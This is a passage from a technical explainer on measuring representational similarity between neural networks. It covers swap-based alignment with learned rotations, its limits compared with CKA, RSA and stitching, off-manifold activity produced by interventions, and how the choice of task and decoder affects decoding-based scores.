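3. Replace the target's first block with the source's, leave the second block alone, and rotate the activity back.
4. Let the target finish its computation, and check whether it now behaves as the source did.
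5. Train the rotations, but not the networks, to make these swaps succeed. Include swaps in both directions and swaps within a single network.
6. Measure accuracy on new swaps and report the worst direction.

For a layer $X$ and a copy padded with noise, $[X\;Z]$, the rotations can put $X$ in the first block and $Z$ in the second. If the noise has no outgoing weight, every swap succeeds, however strong the noise is.

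Grant tested MAS on small networks that count. Each network read between 1 and 20 symbols and then had to produce the same number of responses. Some networks were recurrent and kept a running count in their hidden state. The others were transformers, which according to earlier work recompute the count at each step. The hidden states of the two types appeared considerably similar under CKA and RSA, but swaps between them often failed. This would be expected if the transformers do not rely on a stored count.

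The opposite case is weaker evidence against correlation. RSA gave a low score to the input layers of two recurrent networks that could exchange activity almost perfectly. But Grant notes that the score rose nearly to its maximum when Pearson correlation replaced rank correlation, so the low score was partly due to the choice of RSA variant.

MAS is also stricter than stitching. In the recurrent networks, a stitching map limited to two dimensions worked almost perfectly, while MAS needed about four. Stitching replaces all of the receiver's activity, so it needs only one workable pattern for each answer and can draw on parts of the sender that the sender does not use. A MAS swap has to work with whatever remains in the target's second block, and the swaps within each network push the first block to include only activity that affects behavior.

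But MAS can still match networks that use different features. Suppose each of two networks encodes and outputs only one feature: whether a picture is bright in the first, and whether it contains an animal in the second. A swap can put the first network's brightness value where the second stores its animal value. The second network then outputs yes for every bright picture, just as the first did. MAS counts a swap as successful when the second network reproduces the first's output, so it would give these networks a perfect score even though they have no feature in common.

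Specifying which feature the swap should transfer prevents this. Grant did so for networks with different counting rules, such as reporting the count or its remainder after division by 4. A successful swap had to transfer the count, and the target network then applied its own rule. These swaps succeeded less often than swaps within one network, so the networks appear to represent numbers differently. In the picture example, the brightness network has no animal feature to transfer. If it had one but didn't use it, swapping that feature between two pictures within the network would not change its answers, which would show that the feature was unused.

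Swaps can also mislead by producing activity that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with activity confined to a disk of radius $r$. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the disk's edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a point outside the disk, at a distance of $\sqrt2\,r$ from the center. They found that three common ways of intervening on networks can produce such unnatural activity. It is harmless if it does not affect later layers, as when the change is in a noise unit with no outgoing weight. But it may also activate normally silent pathways, which can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Adding a training objective that keeps swapped activity close to natural activity reduced the problem in a language model without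 lowering accuracy.

There is still little evidence for MAS on larger models. In one experiment, Grant fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or nontoxic. Toxic copies exchanged activity more successfully with one another than with nontoxic ones, but nontoxic copies showed no significant difference. MAS is also hard to apply to brains because researchers can rarely write activity back into neurons. A variant of MAS can train the rotations from recordings alone, but confirming the result would still require stimulating the brain.

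### Choosing the task and the decoder

Every task-restricted score depends on the choice of a task, which CKA does not require. The same two networks can score 1 when the task is telling cats from trucks and 0 when it is telling one breed of cat from another. Restricting the measure is useful when a study concerns one known task, such as a medical diagnosis. When researchers don't yet know what a layer is for, they can easily choose a task that leaves out the most important difference between the networks.

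DVC also depends on the decoder. Qian and colleagues got lower DVC between the two monkeys with decoders more flexible than linear ones, probably because those decoders overfitted. A decoder can also use information that training did not add. A linear decoder could tell two classes apart with 70 percent accuracy from raw pixels, so DVC needs an untrained network as a baseline, just as CKA does.

Researchers also have to fit a new decoder for each network. Braun and colleagues let the weights of linear networks drift among solutions that all gave the same output, and a decoder fitted at the start soon failed. Reusing it would have suggested that the network had lost information when only the arrangement of its activity had changed.

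Measures based on linear decoding cannot detect some differences between networks, whatever the task. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary networks that classify handwritten digits with networks whose units form clusters, each responding sharply to one digit. When each group was compared with ordinary networks, CKA was 0.976 for both. A measure of how the units were organized gave 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the clustered ones. A linear decoder can combine units freely, so it makes no difference to decoding whether a feature is in one unit or spread over many.

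Adding more tasks does not make the choice of tasks neutral. As the targets come to cover every direction equally, the sum $\sum_k t_kt_k^\top$ approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the score becomes CKA or CCA again, which count useless features. Reporting a separate score for each of a few tasks is more informative, since an average could hide a task on which the two networks have nothing in common.
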